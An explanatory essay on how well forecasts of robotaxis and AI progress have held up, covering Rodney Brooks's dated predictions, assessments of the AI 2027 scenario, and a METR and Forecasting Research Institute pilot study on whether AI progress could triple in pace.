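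Forecasts of machines in everyday use have often been too optimistic. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Saxena predicted an explosion in robots' abilities by 2026, and Waymo reached only half the weekly rides projected from its earlier growth.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, had expected such delays. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions, many of which gave a date before which something wouldn't happen. He has publicly scored them every New Year's Day since. He wrote that no major American city would have even a restricted driverless taxi service before 2022, and that such services wouldn't reach 50 of the country's 100 largest cities before 2028. He didn't expect a laboratory robot to be able to find its way around almost any American home before 2026, or an affordable robot to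 do so before 2035.

Brooks's dates for driverless taxis have held up well. Paid driverless rides began in San Francisco in 2022, and Waymo was in 15 cities in October 2026. But a prediction that something won't happen before a given date fails only if it happens early, so a forecaster can get a good score by being very cautious. His list is most useful as a check on the people who promised these machines sooner.

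Developers can train a system for a benchmark, and it only has to pass the test in a laboratory. A taxi service needs cars that almost never fail, as well as permission to operate, money and maintenance. Progress on the MATH benchmark was faster than forecast, but anyone who concluded that AI generally advances faster than predicted would have been badly wrong about robotaxis. Real-world adoption doesn't always fall short of forecasts, however. Revenue at leading AI companies depends on use, and it has exceeded even an aggressive forecast.

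That forecast was *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 with enough details and dates for people to grade it. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that nearly everything the scenario described for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, about a month late. In its own first assessment, the AI Futures Project estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It raised that estimate to between 70% and 90% in August 2026.

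These averages combine very different results. Second Thoughts objected that the figure of 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's contribution to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later overtook it. According to Naam, the scenario's estimate of the length of real tasks that AI could complete was more than a hundred times too high. The scenario also predicted that China's government would bring the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, which didn't happen.

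In November 2026, the group announced that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Within a year, this had gone from the scenario's worst result on capability to its most impressive. AI probably started to help much more, but nobody measures this contribution well, and the group had already revised its estimate of how much AI was helping at the scenario's start.

Readers also disagreed about what *AI 2027* had predicted. When it came out, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year, but his median was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The most likely year comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Longterm Wiki reports that several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the forecast's shift to later dates look larger than it was.

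A forecaster can also expect too much one year and too little the next. Early in 2025, Greenblatt saw fairly compelling arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August. He later concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that progress had been somewhat faster than usual, with no very large jump. For 2026 he expected only a small speed-up from AI, and METR's central estimate was well above that. Correcting for one year's error may therefore increase the error in the next forecast.

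### Forecasting acceleration itself

Forecasting the pace of AI progress doesn't require defining AGI. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that the pace of progress would triple.

The study measured progress from an old model to a new one by the growth in effective compute, which is how many times more computing a team with the old algorithms would need to match the new model, given about three months to adapt. The question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, or a millionfold in total, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

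The median expert gave this jump a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought improvements after pre-training were its most likely source, and neither expected the supply of computing to accelerate much.

METR's later findings at Anthropic come closer to this threshold than a doubling suggests, because the pilot used an older baseline. Growth in the Capabilities Index had already risen from about 8 points a year to 15 around April 2024. If Anthropic followed that trend and then doubled its pace, it is now moving more than three times as fast as the field did before April 2024. This assumes that each point represents the same multiple of effective compute, an assumption the AI Futures Project's model also makes. But the index doesn't measure progress well as far back as 2018, and Anthropic would have to keep up the pace for two years to meet the threshold.

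The participants also estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration if AI had first passed a particular test. When asked to assume that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, superforecasters raised their median from 8% to 18%, while experts stayed at about 20%. Passing that test would therefore remove most of the disagreement between the two groups about acceleration. Beating people at research tasks lasting a day would change the forecasts little, because many participants already expected AI to do that by 2027.

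Conditional forecasts are hard to check because the condition may never be met. Computers may eventually produce more of them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

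The pilot was small, and on several questions the participants' answers differed by factors of a thousand or more. Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about what acceleration would do to the world. They estimated the chance of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The median expert gave each event more than an 18% chance, and the median superforecaster less than 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. Most experts took rapid acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use, whereas superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such extremes.
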